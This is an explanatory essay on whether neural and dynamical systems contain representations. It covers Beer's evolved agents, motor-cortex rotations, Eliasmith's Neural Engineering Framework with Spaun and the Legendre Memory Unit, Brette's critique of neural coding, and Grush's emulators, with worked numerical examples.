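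The argument also depends on already having the equations. Nobody has them for a brain, and researchers often find the important variables by asking what a group of neurons might be representing. Chemero recognised that a dynamical approach needs some other guide to discovery, and in his book he proposed Gibson's ecological psychology. This guide works best where a theorist can identify the relevant quantity in the light reaching the eye, such as tau.

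Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011) oppose treating mechanisms and representations as the model for all explanation in cognitive science. They discuss Bechtel's favourite case, the daily clock in fruit flies. The gene *per* codes for the protein PER, which enters the cell nucleus and suppresses the gene. As the protein gradually breaks down, the gene becomes active again. They accept that this is a mechanistic explanation, with parts that interact to produce the rhythm. The equations for these interactions can explain why the level of PER oscillates. But to explain why a fly becomes active at a suitable hour, we must also relate the cycle to day and night, and that relation is what people mean when they say the clock represents the time.

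### Beer's falling shapes

Chemero's claim requires a case in which the equations are complete but the behaviour is more interesting than an engine's. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, published one in 2003. His simulated agent had to move left and right along the ground to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds.

Seven distance sensors pointed upwards in a fan. Each fed a sensory neuron, and the sensory neurons fed five interconnected interneurons, which drove two motor neurons. Every neuron was leaky, like the leaky version of the LIP model, and its input was a weighted sum of other neurons' activity plus any signal from a sensor. Beer used a genetic algorithm to set the weights instead of choosing them himself. The algorithm scores many random networks on the task, copies the better ones with small changes and repeats the process.

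The best agent brought the falling object near the middle of its field of view and then moved back and forth beneath it. Eventually it either settled under the object or moved away. To find out when the agent committed to one or the other, Beer replaced circles with diamonds, and diamonds with circles, at different moments during the fall. After an early swap the agent responded to the new shape, but after a late one it continued what it had been doing. The commitment developed as the agent scanned, and its movements helped produce the differences in how the two shapes registered on its sensors.

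Beer analysed the system at three levels: the agent and object together, how each influenced the other, and the contributions of individual neurons. He argued that the results challenged traditional notions of representation. The agent can discriminate circles from diamonds without first forming an internal label, "circle", and then acting on it, which counts against the view that perception is labelling followed by action. This doesn't rule out that the interneurons carry usable information about shape. The swaps also don't show how the agent uses such information, because they changed the object and not the neurons.

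Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in those mechanisms. Beer's analysis goes down to the neurons, whereas the law that Haken, Kelso and Bunz proposed describes only behaviour.

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams asked how a dynamical explanation relates to an informational one. They used an agent evolved to perform a harder task. Two objects of different sizes fell one after the other, and whether the agent should catch or avoid the second depended on whether it was larger or smaller than the first. The agent again had distance sensors, a small recurrent network and two motor neurons.

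The informational analysis used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the first object comes in four equally likely sizes, learning its size removes two bits of uncertainty. A neuron with a distinct state for each size carries both bits. If it only separates the two smaller sizes from the two larger ones, it carries one. Beer and Williams calculated such quantities for each part of the agent at each moment, which let them follow information about the first object until the agent combined it with information about the second. The dynamical analysis described the same episode as movement through state space. First objects of different sizes left the system at different points in that space, and the second object then moved it towards catching or avoiding, depending on the point it had reached.

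The two analyses fit together because a neuron carries information about size exactly when different sizes tend to leave it in different states. All the numbers in the informational analysis follow from the equations and the range of objects, but the analysis was still worth doing. A list of equations and weights doesn't show which part of the agent preserves an object's size after the object is gone, just as a list of a program's instructions doesn't show what the program is for. So Chemero's claim seems too strong if it means that no further description can improve on complete equations.

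Information is still not content, though here the case for use is unusually good. Once the first object has gone, its size can affect the agent's choice only through the agent's own state, meaning its neurons and its position. If someone put the agent into the state that a large object leaves behind after it had seen a small one, it would treat the second object as if the first had been large. Defenders of representation would call that a false memory. (Whether the absence of the object is what makes the difference is a separate dispute, which also began in 1991.)

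### Motor cortex

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the motor cortex, an area of the brain that helps to control voluntary movement. In the 1960s Edward Evarts recorded from single neurons in monkeys and found that their activity often followed the force the animal exerted. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that many neurons fire most for arm movements in one preferred direction, and less as the movement turns away from it:

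firing rate = b + k cos(θ − θₚ),

where θ is the direction of the movement, θₚ is the neuron's preferred direction and b and k are constants. Take four neurons that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let k be 15 spikes per second. A reach at 30 degrees changes their rates from the baseline by about +13, +7.5, −13 and −7.5. If each neuron "votes" for its preferred direction by that amount, the votes add up to an arrow 26 units along and 15 up, which points at 30 degrees. Georgopoulos called this arrow the population vector, and it led many researchers to say that motor cortex represents the direction of movement.

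Other researchers found that firing varied with speed, joint angles or muscle activity, all of which vary together when an arm moves. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov showed that if the cortex simply activated muscles, the mechanics of the arm would make its neurons appear to encode direction. Many neurons also change their preferred direction between planning a movement and making it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each neuron encodes a single parameter.

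Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues proposed a different question. Instead of asking what each neuron encodes, they asked what rule takes the whole population from one state to the next:

dr/dt = f(r) + u,

where r is the list of firing rates and u is input from elsewhere. In a study published in 2012, they reported that during reaches the population's state rotates in some planes of state space, although the reach itself is not a repeating movement. The state before the reach determined where the rotation began and how large it was.

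In two dimensions, a pure rotation follows

dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx.

If the state makes two turns a second, it goes halfway round in a quarter of a second. If it starts at (1, 0), x falls from 1 to −1; if it starts at (0, 1), x goes from 0 to −1 and back to 0. A muscle that followed x would receive two different commands from the same rule. On this view, planning puts the population in the right starting state, and the network's dynamics then produce the movement.

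In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues offered an explanation for why planning a movement doesn't move the arm. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, one rate can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing the muscle's total input. They found that much of the preparatory activity in motor cortex cancels out in roughly this way.

Critics questioned what the rotations show. If two neurons rise and fall in the same way but one lags by a quarter of a cycle, their joint state traces a circle whatever is causing the activity. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that neurons responding one after another are enough to produce the published patterns. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham had already compared real recordings with artificial data that had the same correlations across neurons, times and reaches, and found stronger rotation in the real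 recordings. The rotations are therefore probably not just a by-product of those correlations, but this doesn't establish that motor cortex generates them by itself.

Other evidence suggests that the motor cortex doesn't produce this pattern on its own. In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues switched off the thalamus, which sends input to the cortex, while mice reached for food. This disrupted the cortical activity and the movement at every stage of the reach. In 2021 Hari Teja Kalidindi and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated arm and found rotations even in networks without recurrent connections, because feedback from the arm could produce them. They also found rotations in monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Aneesha Suresh and colleagues found much weaker rotations when monkeys grasped objects than when they reached. The arm and the cortex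 seem to be coupled, like the engine and its governor, so looking only at the cortex could mislead us about where the pattern comes from.

More recent experiments support the claim that the dynamics constrain the activity, though they also give movement parameters a role again. Emily Oby and colleagues (2025) had monkeys move a cursor using activity in motor cortex. They identified the paths that the activity normally took through state space, then asked the monkeys to produce the same states in reverse order. The monkeys couldn't, even though they could see how their activity differed from what the task required and were rewarded for succeeding. We would expect this if connections in the network limit how its state can change, but it is hard to explain if the activity merely follows whatever movement the animal intends.

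Andrea Colins Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that the direction of a monkey's reach corresponds to the path its motor cortex activity takes, and the reach's speed corresponds to how quickly the activity moves along that path. A dynamical account can therefore also specify where information about direction and speed is. The two approaches differ on how the cortex produces movement and whether single neurons have stable parameters to encode, but both are compatible with the population's state carrying information about the coming reach.

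The preparatory state is the best candidate for a representation here. It varies with the planned reach, it occurs before the arm moves, and later activity depends on it. Bechtel would presumably count it as standing in for that reach. To test this, an experimenter could wait until a monkey is planning one reach, put its cortex into the state that normally precedes another, and see which reach it makes. In a related experiment in 2007, Churchland and Shenoy electrically stimulated premotor cortex, an area involved in planning, around the time of the signal to move. The monkeys' reaches started later than usual. So preparation helps an animal to move promptly, but the experiment couldn't show whether a different preparatory state would have sent the arm somewhere else.

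## Eliasmith's account of neural representation as the state of a control system, from 2003

Dynamical theorists wrote equations for how a system changes and often doubted that its variables stood for anything. Eliasmith, who works in philosophy and engineering at the University of Waterloo, kept such equations but identified their variables with neural representations. He and the neuroscientist Charles Anderson set out this approach, later known as the Neural Engineering Framework, in their 2003 book *Neural Engineering*. The framework provides a method for building networks of spiking neurons that carry out a chosen task, and a view of what it is for neurons to represent something.

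### Classical and modern control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to make systems such as aircraft and chemical plants behave as intended. Classical control theory, which engineers used in the 1940s to guide weapons, described a system only by how its outputs depended on its inputs. It dealt with one variable at a time and relied on graphs and rules of thumb. The cyberneticists of that decade applied it to living things and, like the behaviourists, did not examine what happened inside the animal.

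Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman and others developed modern control theory, which describes the inside of a system too. Its basic equation is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x is a list of state variables and u is the input. The matrix A gives the effect of the present state on its own rate of change, and B gives the effect of the input. In a car, for example, speed is a state variable, because the effect of the pedal depends on how fast the car is already going.

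Eliasmith finds it puzzling that cognitive scientists missed this development. They began to look inside the black box at about the same time as the engineers, but they expected to find a computer there. When the dynamical theorists rejected the computer, they took the Watt governor, a standard example from classical control, as their model. Eliasmith argues that they would therefore inherit the limits of the classical theory. This criticism seems a little unfair, since the governor's equations already contain state variables.

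Eliasmith's better complaint is that dynamical models of cognition often use variables such as "motivation" without explaining how to measure them in a brain. If a control theorist claims that a particular group of neurons represents a state variable x, she has to say how x relates to their spikes, and recordings can then show that she is wrong.

Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, admits that control theory and the general mathematics of dynamical systems are equivalent. He also grants that a simple computer with finitely many states could in principle describe everything a brain does, because noise limits how many states a brain can distinguish. His case for control theory is therefore practical. He wants a description that maps simply onto measurements, divides the brain into useful parts, accounts for noise and shows where to intervene. Statistical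 models often don't show where to intervene. For instance, objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli predicted such misjudgements well by estimating what speeds each person expects, but their model gives little indication of which mechanism produces the error.

### Encoding and decoding

The framework's first principle is that nonlinear encoding and weighted linear decoding together define a neural representation. Similarly, in Morse code, one operator encodes letters as dots and dashes and another decodes them. Neuroscientists often describe only the encoding, by showing an animal a stimulus and reporting which neurons fire. Eliasmith thinks this is not enough, because neural activity couldn't stand in for a stimulus if nothing about the stimulus could be recovered from it.

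For a single quantity x, such as an object's position, the firing rate of neuron i is

aᵢ(x) = Gᵢ(αᵢeᵢx + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on which direction makes the neuron fire faster. The constant αᵢ sets how sensitive the neuron is, bᵢ is a background current, and Gᵢ converts the total current into a firing rate. A graph of the rate against x is the neuron's tuning curve. These curves vary greatly among real neurons, and none is a straight line, if only because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

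The estimate of x is a weighted sum of the rates,

x̂ = Σᵢ dᵢaᵢ(x),

and the weights dᵢ are called decoders. To find them, the modeller uses least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible, averaged over the values that x can take.

Consider two neurons that respond to an object x degrees to the right of the midline, with positions on the left negative. One fires at max(0, x) spikes per second and the other at max(0, −x). An object at 10 degrees gives the rates (10, 0), and an object at −10 gives (0, 10). If those are two of the test positions and the midline is the third, the total squared error is

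(10 − 10d₁)² + (−10 − 10d₂)².

This is zero when the decoders are (1, −1). With these decoders, the neurons' sharply bent response curves combine into a straight line, because each neuron supplies the half of the line that the other lacks.

Noise changes the best decoders. If each rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 spikes per second, the expected error grows by 4(d₁² + d₂²) at each of the three positions, and the best decoders shrink to about (0.89, −0.89). The estimate for an object at 10 degrees then averages 8.9 degrees but varies less. Adding neurons helps much more, because averaging over a hundred neurons of each kind with independent noise would cut the random error to a tenth.

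Georgopoulos's population vector is a decoding of this general type that uses each neuron's preferred direction as that neuron's decoder. Eliasmith, in *Computational neuroscience*, points out that these decoders are far from optimal and that least squares gives the best ones.

Neurons produce separate spikes, so the framework must also decode over time. The simplest method is to place a copy of a fixed curve at the time of each spike and add the copies up. Methods of this kind recover nearly all the information available in the spike trains of some real neurons, but the best curves begin before the spike, so an animal's neurons could not use them. Eliasmith and Anderson instead used the current that a spike causes in the receiving neuron as the curve. This current rises quickly and then dies away, so it smooths a train of spikes into a continuous signal. Some information is lost, but extra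 neurons can make up for it.

Eliasmith's account partly dissolves an old dispute about whether neurons carry information in their average firing rate or in the timing of their spikes. Researchers often measure rates over about 100 milliseconds, but animals can act on one or two spikes that arrive a few milliseconds apart. When the same decaying current is used to decode both kinds of signal, a slowly changing signal looks like a rate code and a rapidly changing one looks like a timing code.

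### Computing by decoding differently

According to the second principle, neurons compute a function of x when the next stage uses different decoders. If the decoders are (1, 1) instead of (1, −1), the two neurons yield 10 for an object 10 degrees to either side of the midline. This is |x|, the object's distance from the midline. The neurons' activity is the same with either set of decoders.

Two neurons don't allow many functions, however. The best decoders for x² over the range from −10 to 10 are (7.5, 7.5), which give 75 instead of 100 and 37.5 instead of 25. Adding neurons that start to fire only beyond 5 degrees would let the curve bend there and come closer to x². The variety of real tuning curves is useful because each bend gives later neurons something to build a new function from.

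No part of the circuit has to write down x or |x| along the way. Suppose the two neurons connect to a second pair with the same preferences. Each connection weight is the sender's decoder multiplied by the receiver's sensitivity and preferred sign, and if the sensitivities are all 1, the weights are:

| What the second pair receives | Weights into its right-preferring neuron | Weights into its left-preferring neuron |
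|---|---|---|
| x | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| \|x\| | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

With the first row of weights, an object at −10 gives the right-preferring neuron an input of −10, so it stays silent. The other neuron gets an input of 10, so it fires. Eliasmith says that there are no "little decoders" in the head, because the weights combine decoding and encoding. An anatomist who measured the weights would not find the two separately.

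The method also differs from most connectionist modelling in that a modeller with a hypothesis about what a brain area does can calculate weights that implement it, instead of relying on training to find them. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, for example, proposed that the visual system works like a Kalman filter, a procedure for combining predictions with noisy measurements. It is hard to know how to train a network to be a Kalman filter, but the framework allows a modeller to build one from spiking neurons and compare their activity with recordings.

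### Choosing what the neurons represent

If we can decode both an object's position, x, and its distance from the midline, |x|, from the same activity, it isn't obvious which of them the neurons represent. Eliasmith's rule is that a population represents the decoded quantity that determines all the others. Position determines distance from the midline, but an object at a distance of 10 could be on either side. So the two neurons represent position.

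The rule doesn't always pick out one quantity. With decoders (2, −1), the neurons yield a quantity y that equals 2x on the right and x on the left, so an object at 10 degrees gives 20 and an object at −10 gives −10. Each of x and y is a function of the other. Eliasmith raises the same problem about position and its square, which also determine each other if the positions are all on one side.

He answers that the right quantities are those that belong to a "coherent, consistent, and useful theory" of the world. Position, x, does well by this standard. When an animal turns its head 5 degrees to the right, x falls by 5 for every object, but y falls by 10 for objects that stay on the right and by 5 for those on the left. A theory that used y would need more complicated laws for no benefit.

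The appeal to usefulness works against artificial quantities like y, but it helps less in choosing between two sensible theories. In the dispute about the frog's tectum, for example, zoologists have good uses for the category "food", as vision researchers do for "small, dark and moving". The appeal also makes what a neuron represents depend partly on which theories people find useful. Eliasmith seems comfortable with this, since he calls higher-level representations theoretical postulates and expects the most coherent and predictive account of them to prevail.

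What the population represents also depends on which decodings the rule covers. If every later neuron used only |x|, the distance from the midline, an experimenter could still recover the position x from the same activity. The population would represent position if the rule counted the experimenter's decoding, but only distance if it counted just the decodings built into the brain's connections. The second version of the rule fits better with Eliasmith's aim of explaining how the system itself works.

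Two objects at once create a different problem. If one is 10 degrees to the left and the other 10 degrees to the right, the rates may be (10, 10). The position decoders then give 0 and the distance decoders give 20. The decoded distance is no longer a function of the decoded position, so the neurons can't be representing a single position.

Neurons in LIP fire most for objects near a preferred position and less for those further away, and together they can register several objects, with more activity for some than for others. Eliasmith suggests that they represent a function, a curve over possible positions. Two peaks would stand for two objects, and a wide peak might indicate uncertainty about an object's position, although he notes that nobody had tested this directly in LIP. The same mathematics applies, because weighted sums can encode and decode curves just as they can numbers.

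### The neural integrator

The third principle is that neural representations are the state variables of a control system. The standard equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu can't apply directly to neurons, because the current caused by each spike fades. If it fades exponentially with time constant τ, a population that receives feedback A′x and input B′u obeys

τ(dx/dt) = −x + A′x + B′u.

Dividing by τ gives

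dx/dt = ((A′ − I)/τ)x + (B′/τ)u,

where I is the identity matrix, or simply 1 if there is only one state variable. This matches the standard equation if (A′ − I)/τ = A and B′/τ = B, so

A′ = τA + I and B′ = τB.

An engineer can take any linear system from a control theory textbook and work out what feedback and input would make neurons behave like it.

The integrator from the first section keeps its value when the input stops, so A = 0 and B = 1. For neurons this means A′ = 1 and B′ = τ. The population has to feed its own value back to itself to replace what decays, and it has to multiply its input by τ. With τ = 0.1 seconds, an input of 5 degrees per second becomes 0.5 degrees. The equation gives 0.1(dx/dt) = 0.5, so x rises at 5 degrees per second, matching the input.

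The feedback must be very accurate. If its gain is g instead of 1, then without input dx/dt = −((1 − g)/τ)x, and the memory decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). The table shows what happens to a remembered position of 10 degrees with τ = 0.1 seconds.

| Feedback gain | Time constant | Value after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no decay | 10 degrees |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 7.4 degrees |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds | 2.2 degrees |
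| 1.01 | grows, 10 seconds | 13.5 degrees |

An integrator in the brainstem holds the eyes still when a person looks to one side. In the dark, the eyes drift back towards the middle with a time constant of about 20 seconds. This rate of drift would require a feedback gain of 0.995 if the synaptic time constant, τ, is 0.1 seconds. If τ is 0.005 seconds, which is closer to the value for the brain's fastest excitatory connections, the gain would have to be 0.99975. Such models therefore lead to claims that physiologists can check about which receptors a memory circuit needs.

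Decoding errors also matter, because the feedback passes through the decoders. The state drifts up where the decoded value is slightly too high and down where it is too low, until it settles at a point where the decoded value matches the state. A network built to remember any position will therefore remember some positions better than others, and its pattern of errors should show which ones.

### Spaun and the Legendre Memory Unit

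By 2010 researchers had used the framework to model the barn owl's hearing, the rat's navigation and the zebrafish's swimming, all small systems. In 2012 Eliasmith and six colleagues published Spaun, a model of 2.5 million spiking neurons divided into groups that correspond to areas of the brain. It receives images of 28 by 28 pixels and answers by writing with a simulated arm. Spaun performs eight tasks without adjustment between them, because a letter and a digit at the start of each trial indicate which task to perform.

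Spaun's simplest tasks are to copy a handwritten digit and to recognise one. Others involve remembering a list, counting, answering questions about a list, and learning by trial and error which of three options gives the most reward. In the hardest, Spaun has to find a pattern. After seeing 1, 11, 111 and then 4, 44, 444, it should complete 5, 55 with 555. It stores lists and patterns by binding items to roles, as BioSLIE does, and holds the results in populations that work as integrators.

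Spaun recognised about 94 per cent of handwritten digits, against about 98 per cent for people. Like people, it remembered the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, and it took longer to count further. On the pattern problems its adjusted score was 88 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that people average on a similar test. (The adjustment was for the fact that people choose from eight answers whereas Spaun had to produce its own.)

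Spaun's errors are more informative than its scores, because nobody programmed it to forget the middle of a list. But it learns in only one of its tasks, and its designers fixed in advance what nearly every population of neurons represents. Spaun shows that spiking neurons organised in this way can produce a range of behaviour, but not that brains are organised in the same way. It also gives no example of representations that arose without a designer. Xuan Choo's 2018 version has 6.6 million neurons and can also follow instructions for new tasks.

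The framework has also influenced machine learning. An integrator stores one value, but many tasks require a record of how a signal has been changing. In 2019 Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Eliasmith introduced the Legendre Memory Unit, whose state variables together describe the last θ seconds of an input. The version with two state variables is

θ(dm₁/dt) = −m₁ − m₂ + u and θ(dm₂/dt) = 3m₁ − 3m₂ − 3u.

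Let u be the position of an object that is now at 20 degrees. It has been moving right at 10 degrees per second for some time. If θ is 1 second, m₁ will be 15 and m₂ will be −5. Decoders (1, −1) give 20, the present position, and decoders (1, 1) give 10, where the object was a second ago. Decoders (1, 0) give 15, its position half a second ago. By Eliasmith's rule, the pair represents the object's recent path, since each of these positions is a function of that path. Two variables are enough to represent motion at a steady speed, and more variables can represent a more complicated path.

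In one test, networks had to recognise a handwritten digit from its 784 pixels, presented one at a time in a scrambled order. The new unit got about 97 per cent right, and an LSTM, then a standard network for sequences, got about 90 per cent. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues derived the same equations from a more general theory of how to compress a signal's history. That work led to the "state-space models" now used in some language models. Their layers also follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu in discrete steps, but training adjusts the matrices, so a designer can no longer say what x stands for.

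### Whether the decoder belongs to the experimenter

The decoders (1, −1) in the two-neuron example came from someone who knew where the object was. Romain Brette, a French neuroscientist, thinks this makes talk of neural codes misleading. He argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that a supposed code depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't contain.

Suppose the two neurons also fire faster for brighter objects. An object at 10 degrees and another half as bright at 20 degrees both produce the rates (10, 0). An experimenter who uses only the brighter kind will decode position correctly every time, but the animal may not, because it may also see dimmer objects. In the terms Pohl and co-authors (2026) propose for neuroscience, the rates are sensitive to position but not invariant to brightness. This does not settle whether the brain uses the rates.

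Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, had already made a related criticism of his colleagues. They usually measure how likely a neural response is, given a stimulus. An animal has the response and needs to know how likely the stimulus is. These can be very different. Imagine a cell in a frog that fires 90 per cent of the time when a fly is present and 10 per cent of the time when there is none. If flies are present at 1 per cent of moments, the probability of a fly when the cell fires is

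(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

A researcher who looked only at responses to flies would call this a good fly detector.

Eliasmith recommends estimating the stimulus from the neural response and from how often different stimuli occur in the animal's life. The experimenter uses knowledge of the actual stimulus only to check the estimate. He cites work by Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck, William Bialek and colleagues on H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to motion. They got the familiar S-shaped curve when they plotted the average response to each velocity, but nearly a straight line when they used the same data to plot the best estimate of velocity for each response. This helps explain why simple linear decoding works so well.

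In the brightness example, if the two objects are equally common, the best estimate from (10, 0) is 15 degrees. That estimate is always off by 5 degrees, but nothing relying on these two neurons could do better. So a decoder needn't depend on privileged information, though the choice of variable still does, because someone had to decide to relate H1's spikes to velocity rather than to, say, the fly's own turning.

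In *Neural coding*, a reply to his commentators, Brette (2019) raises a more basic objection. A decoder turns a signal back into the kind of thing the message was about, as a telegraph operator turns clicks back into letters. The brain turns spikes into more spikes and eventually into movements, but never into degrees. An encoding that needs a reader who already understands both the code and the world explains nothing and leads to the same regress as Gibson's inner pictures.

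Eliasmith agrees that the brain never decodes in this sense, and his networks contain only connection weights, with no reader. He treats decoders as theoretical entities that nobody can observe directly, like many in physics. A modeller who is wrong about what a population represents will calculate the wrong weights, and the model will then make false predictions about how individual neurons fire. Brette pictures the brain as a bureaucracy that passes messages up and down a chain of command without regard to timing. This picture also doesn't fit Eliasmith's framework, which relies heavily on feedback and time constants.

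The connections settle part of the question independently of any experimenter. In the first row of the table of weights, the second pair of neurons responds only to the difference between the two rates it receives, so rates of (10, 0) and (15, 5) have the same effect on it. One can discover this fact about the circuit whether the network learned its weights or somebody designed them. But reversing the signs of both the decoders and the receivers' preferences leaves every weight unchanged, so the wiring could equally be passing on x or −x. One has to look outside the circuit to say that the difference stands for degrees to the right.

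Brette remains unpersuaded. *BI 235 Romain Brette*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast about his book *The Brain, in Theory*, opens by denying that brains encode information, have representations, compute or predict. One of his examples poses a particular problem for Eliasmith's account. The spiking cells of the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, so one could estimate her speed from their firing rate, and the rest of her body depends on that rate. The cells therefore seem to meet the framework's conditions for representing running speed. The arms of the Watt governor seem to meet the same conditions for engine speed, though van Gelder denied that they were representations.

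### The missing theory of content

Eliasmith concedes that the framework doesn't by itself explain what gives a neural state its meaning, citing Dretske's point that a theory of codes leaves this question open. The framework is mainly an account of vehicles, the states that carry content, but he thinks it favours a two-factor theory of content. Since a representation has both an encoding and a decoding, its content should depend both on what causes it and on how the system uses it.

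Fodor and Lepore had asked what connects the two factors, a state's causes and its role in reasoning. If they are independent, a state could be caused by water's being wet and yet play the role of the thought that 4 is a prime number. Eliasmith replies that this can't happen in his framework, because a decoder always estimates some function of what the neurons encode. If the activity carries no information about prime numbers, no decoder can extract any.

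That rules out absurd combinations but not ordinary mistakes about direction. When the wearer of flipping prisms looks at an object 10 degrees to her right, her two neurons fire at rates (0, 10). With the old decoders, (1, −1), the activity means −10, and she misrepresents where the object is. But an experimenter who fitted new decoders while she wore the prisms would get (−1, 1), and would conclude that the activity correctly means 10. Each set of decoders fits the data it was calculated from, so the mathematics doesn't determine which conditions the modeller should use.

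Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis is roughly that a state is about whatever it depends on most strongly across all the conditions the animal meets. People seldom wear prisms, so over a lifetime the rates (0, 10) usually occur when an object is on the left. The old decoders are therefore correct, and the prism wearer's neurons misrepresent the object's position. The hypothesis improves on the rule that a state means whatever causes it on a given occasion, because it allows the present cause to differ from the usual one.

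The hypothesis runs into trouble, however, because an object affects these neurons only through the light that reaches the eye, so their activity cannot depend more strongly on the object than on that light. Prisms, mirrors and fog weaken the neurons' dependence on the object but not their dependence on the light. Taken literally, the hypothesis therefore implies that the neurons represent the light. In that case the prism wearer's neurons are correct, since the light reaches her eye as it would from an object on the left.

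## Feedback and decoupling, 1991 to 2026

One way to test whether neural activity concerns an object or only the light from it is to remove the light. If an animal reaches for an object it can no longer see, something other than light from the object must be guiding the reach. In 1991 the philosopher John Haugeland made such cases central to his account of representation, which sets three conditions for a system to have representations. Its behaviour must fit things that are not always reliably present to it. It must achieve this fit by using something else to stand in for those things and guide its behaviour. The stand-in must also belong to a general scheme in which a range of states can stand in for a range of conditions.

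Haugeland's contrasting example was a plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun. The sun itself can guide the leaves, so nothing has to stand in for it. But Hagop Atamian and colleagues reported in 2016 that young sunflowers swing back to face east during the night, and that plants moved under a fixed lamp kept swinging for several days. Something in the plant, apparently its daily clock, guides the stem when there is no sun to follow. The clock also has different states for different hours, so it arguably meets the third condition. If it does, either sunflowers represent the sun's position or Haugeland's conditions are too weak.

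Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, used a similar idea to limit the conclusions that can be drawn from Brooks's robots and the Watt governor. Those machines deal with things that keep acting on them, so they may not need stand-ins. Some "representation-hungry" problems, which seem to need stand-ins, involve absent or non-existent things. In others, the relevant things are present but share no simple physical property. A woman who has to collect everything in a room that she has borrowed may be able to see all of it, but borrowed things don't reflect light in any special way. She has to treat very different inputs alike, and it is natural to suppose that some inner state groups them.

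However, an absent object's stand-in isn't necessarily internal. In Beer and Williams's simulation, the first object's size could affect the later choice through the agent's position as well as its neurons. An agent that always ended up further left after a large object could use its position as a record of the object's size, much as people leave a letter by the door to remind themselves to post it.

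### Emulators and the Kalman filter

The philosopher Rick Grush used control theory to explain how a brain could have internal stand-ins. According to Grush (2002), *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, the brain builds emulators, also called forward models, of its body and surroundings. An emulator receives a copy of each motor command and predicts its effect. It normally runs alongside the thing it models and helps interpret sensory signals, but it can also run off-line. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) applied the idea to motor control, imagery and perception.

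Prediction is useful even when the senses are working, because their signals arrive late. If a hand is moving at 50 cm per second and signals about its position take 0.2 seconds to reach the brain, the hand has moved another 10 cm by the time they arrive. One of Grush's examples of off-line use is Murphy, a robot arm with a camera that the engineer Bartlett Mel built in the 1980s. As the arm moved, a network learned to predict the next image from the current image and a command. Murphy could then try out commands on predicted images until it found a way round the obstacles to its target, before moving the arm.

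The Kalman filter, mentioned earlier as a procedure for combining predictions with noisy measurements, shows how the two uses fit together. Suppose an animal estimates that an object is 15 degrees to its right, and turns its head 5 degrees towards it. The emulator predicts that the object will now be at 10 degrees. The prediction has a variance of 4, which means that it is typically off by about 2 degrees. The eyes report 12.5 degrees, with a variance of 1. The filter first calculates a gain,

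K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8,

and then moves the estimate that fraction of the way from the prediction to the measurement:

10 + 0.8 × (12.5 − 10) = 12.

The new estimate has a variance of (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, so it is more reliable than either the prediction or the measurement alone. If the light gets worse, the measurement's variance rises and the gain falls:

| Variance of the measurement | Gain | Estimate | Variance of the estimate |
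|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 12 degrees | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 11.25 degrees | 2 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 10.25 degrees | 3.6 |
| no signal | 0 | 10 degrees | 4 |

With no signal, the estimate depends only on the model. If the animal turns another 5 degrees in the dark, the estimate goes from 10 to 5 and becomes less certain. If the object's unpredictable movements add 3.2 to the variance at each step, then in good light the variance rises from 0.8 back to 4 between measurements, and the gain stays at 0.8. After two missed measurements, the variance of the prediction is 4 + 3.2 + 3.2 = 10.4, so the next measurement gets a gain of 10.4/11.4, or about 0.91.

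Decoupling therefore comes in degrees. The prediction makes up 20 per cent of the estimate in good light, 90 per cent in very poor light and all of it in the dark. The same variable controls the head in all three cases, so it would be odd to say that it represents the object's position only in the dark. Clark and Toribio reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They wanted to replace the sharp division between representational and non-representational systems with a continuum.

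Haugeland required only that the represented thing not *always* be present. On that reading, a state in a tight feedback loop can qualify as a representation, depending on what it would do if the signal stopped. The estimate in the animal's head qualifies, but the governor's arms don't, because they would drop if someone disconnected the spindle from the engine and the spindle stopped.

But the arms don't drop at once. A spindle with a heavy wheel attached would keep turning for a while, and the arms would keep holding the valve where the engine's last speed had put it. Few people would call this a memory of the engine. The wheel just runs down, whereas the emulator's state keeps changing as the object's position would, falling by 5 when the head turns by 5. Such tracking is more demanding than persistence and seems a better criterion, although it excludes the neural integrator when the integrator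 only holds a value.

Chemero had already criticised criteria of this kind in *Representation and "reliable presence"*. He objected that "decoupling" is ambiguous and that such criteria would force many researchers to change how they use the word "representation". A state might count as decoupled from an object that no longer exists, one behind a screen, or one in full view whose signal has not yet reached the brain. A strict criterion would also exclude motion-sensitive neurons in MT if they responded only to motion in view, though neuroscientists routinely say that these neurons represent that motion. Chemero recommended teleological accounts instead, which appeal to what a state is for. Decoupling may be better as evidence of representation than as a definition, since it shows that a state can perform its function without the thing it concerns.

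### Brain, body and world

Some dynamical theorists object to the question itself because it assumes an inside where a stand-in could be. Van Gelder wrote in 1995 that the nervous system, the body and the environment constantly influence one another, so "the true cognitive system is a single unified system embracing all three". The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers likewise argued that the mind extends into the world, and that being outside the skin is not a good reason to exclude something from the mind.

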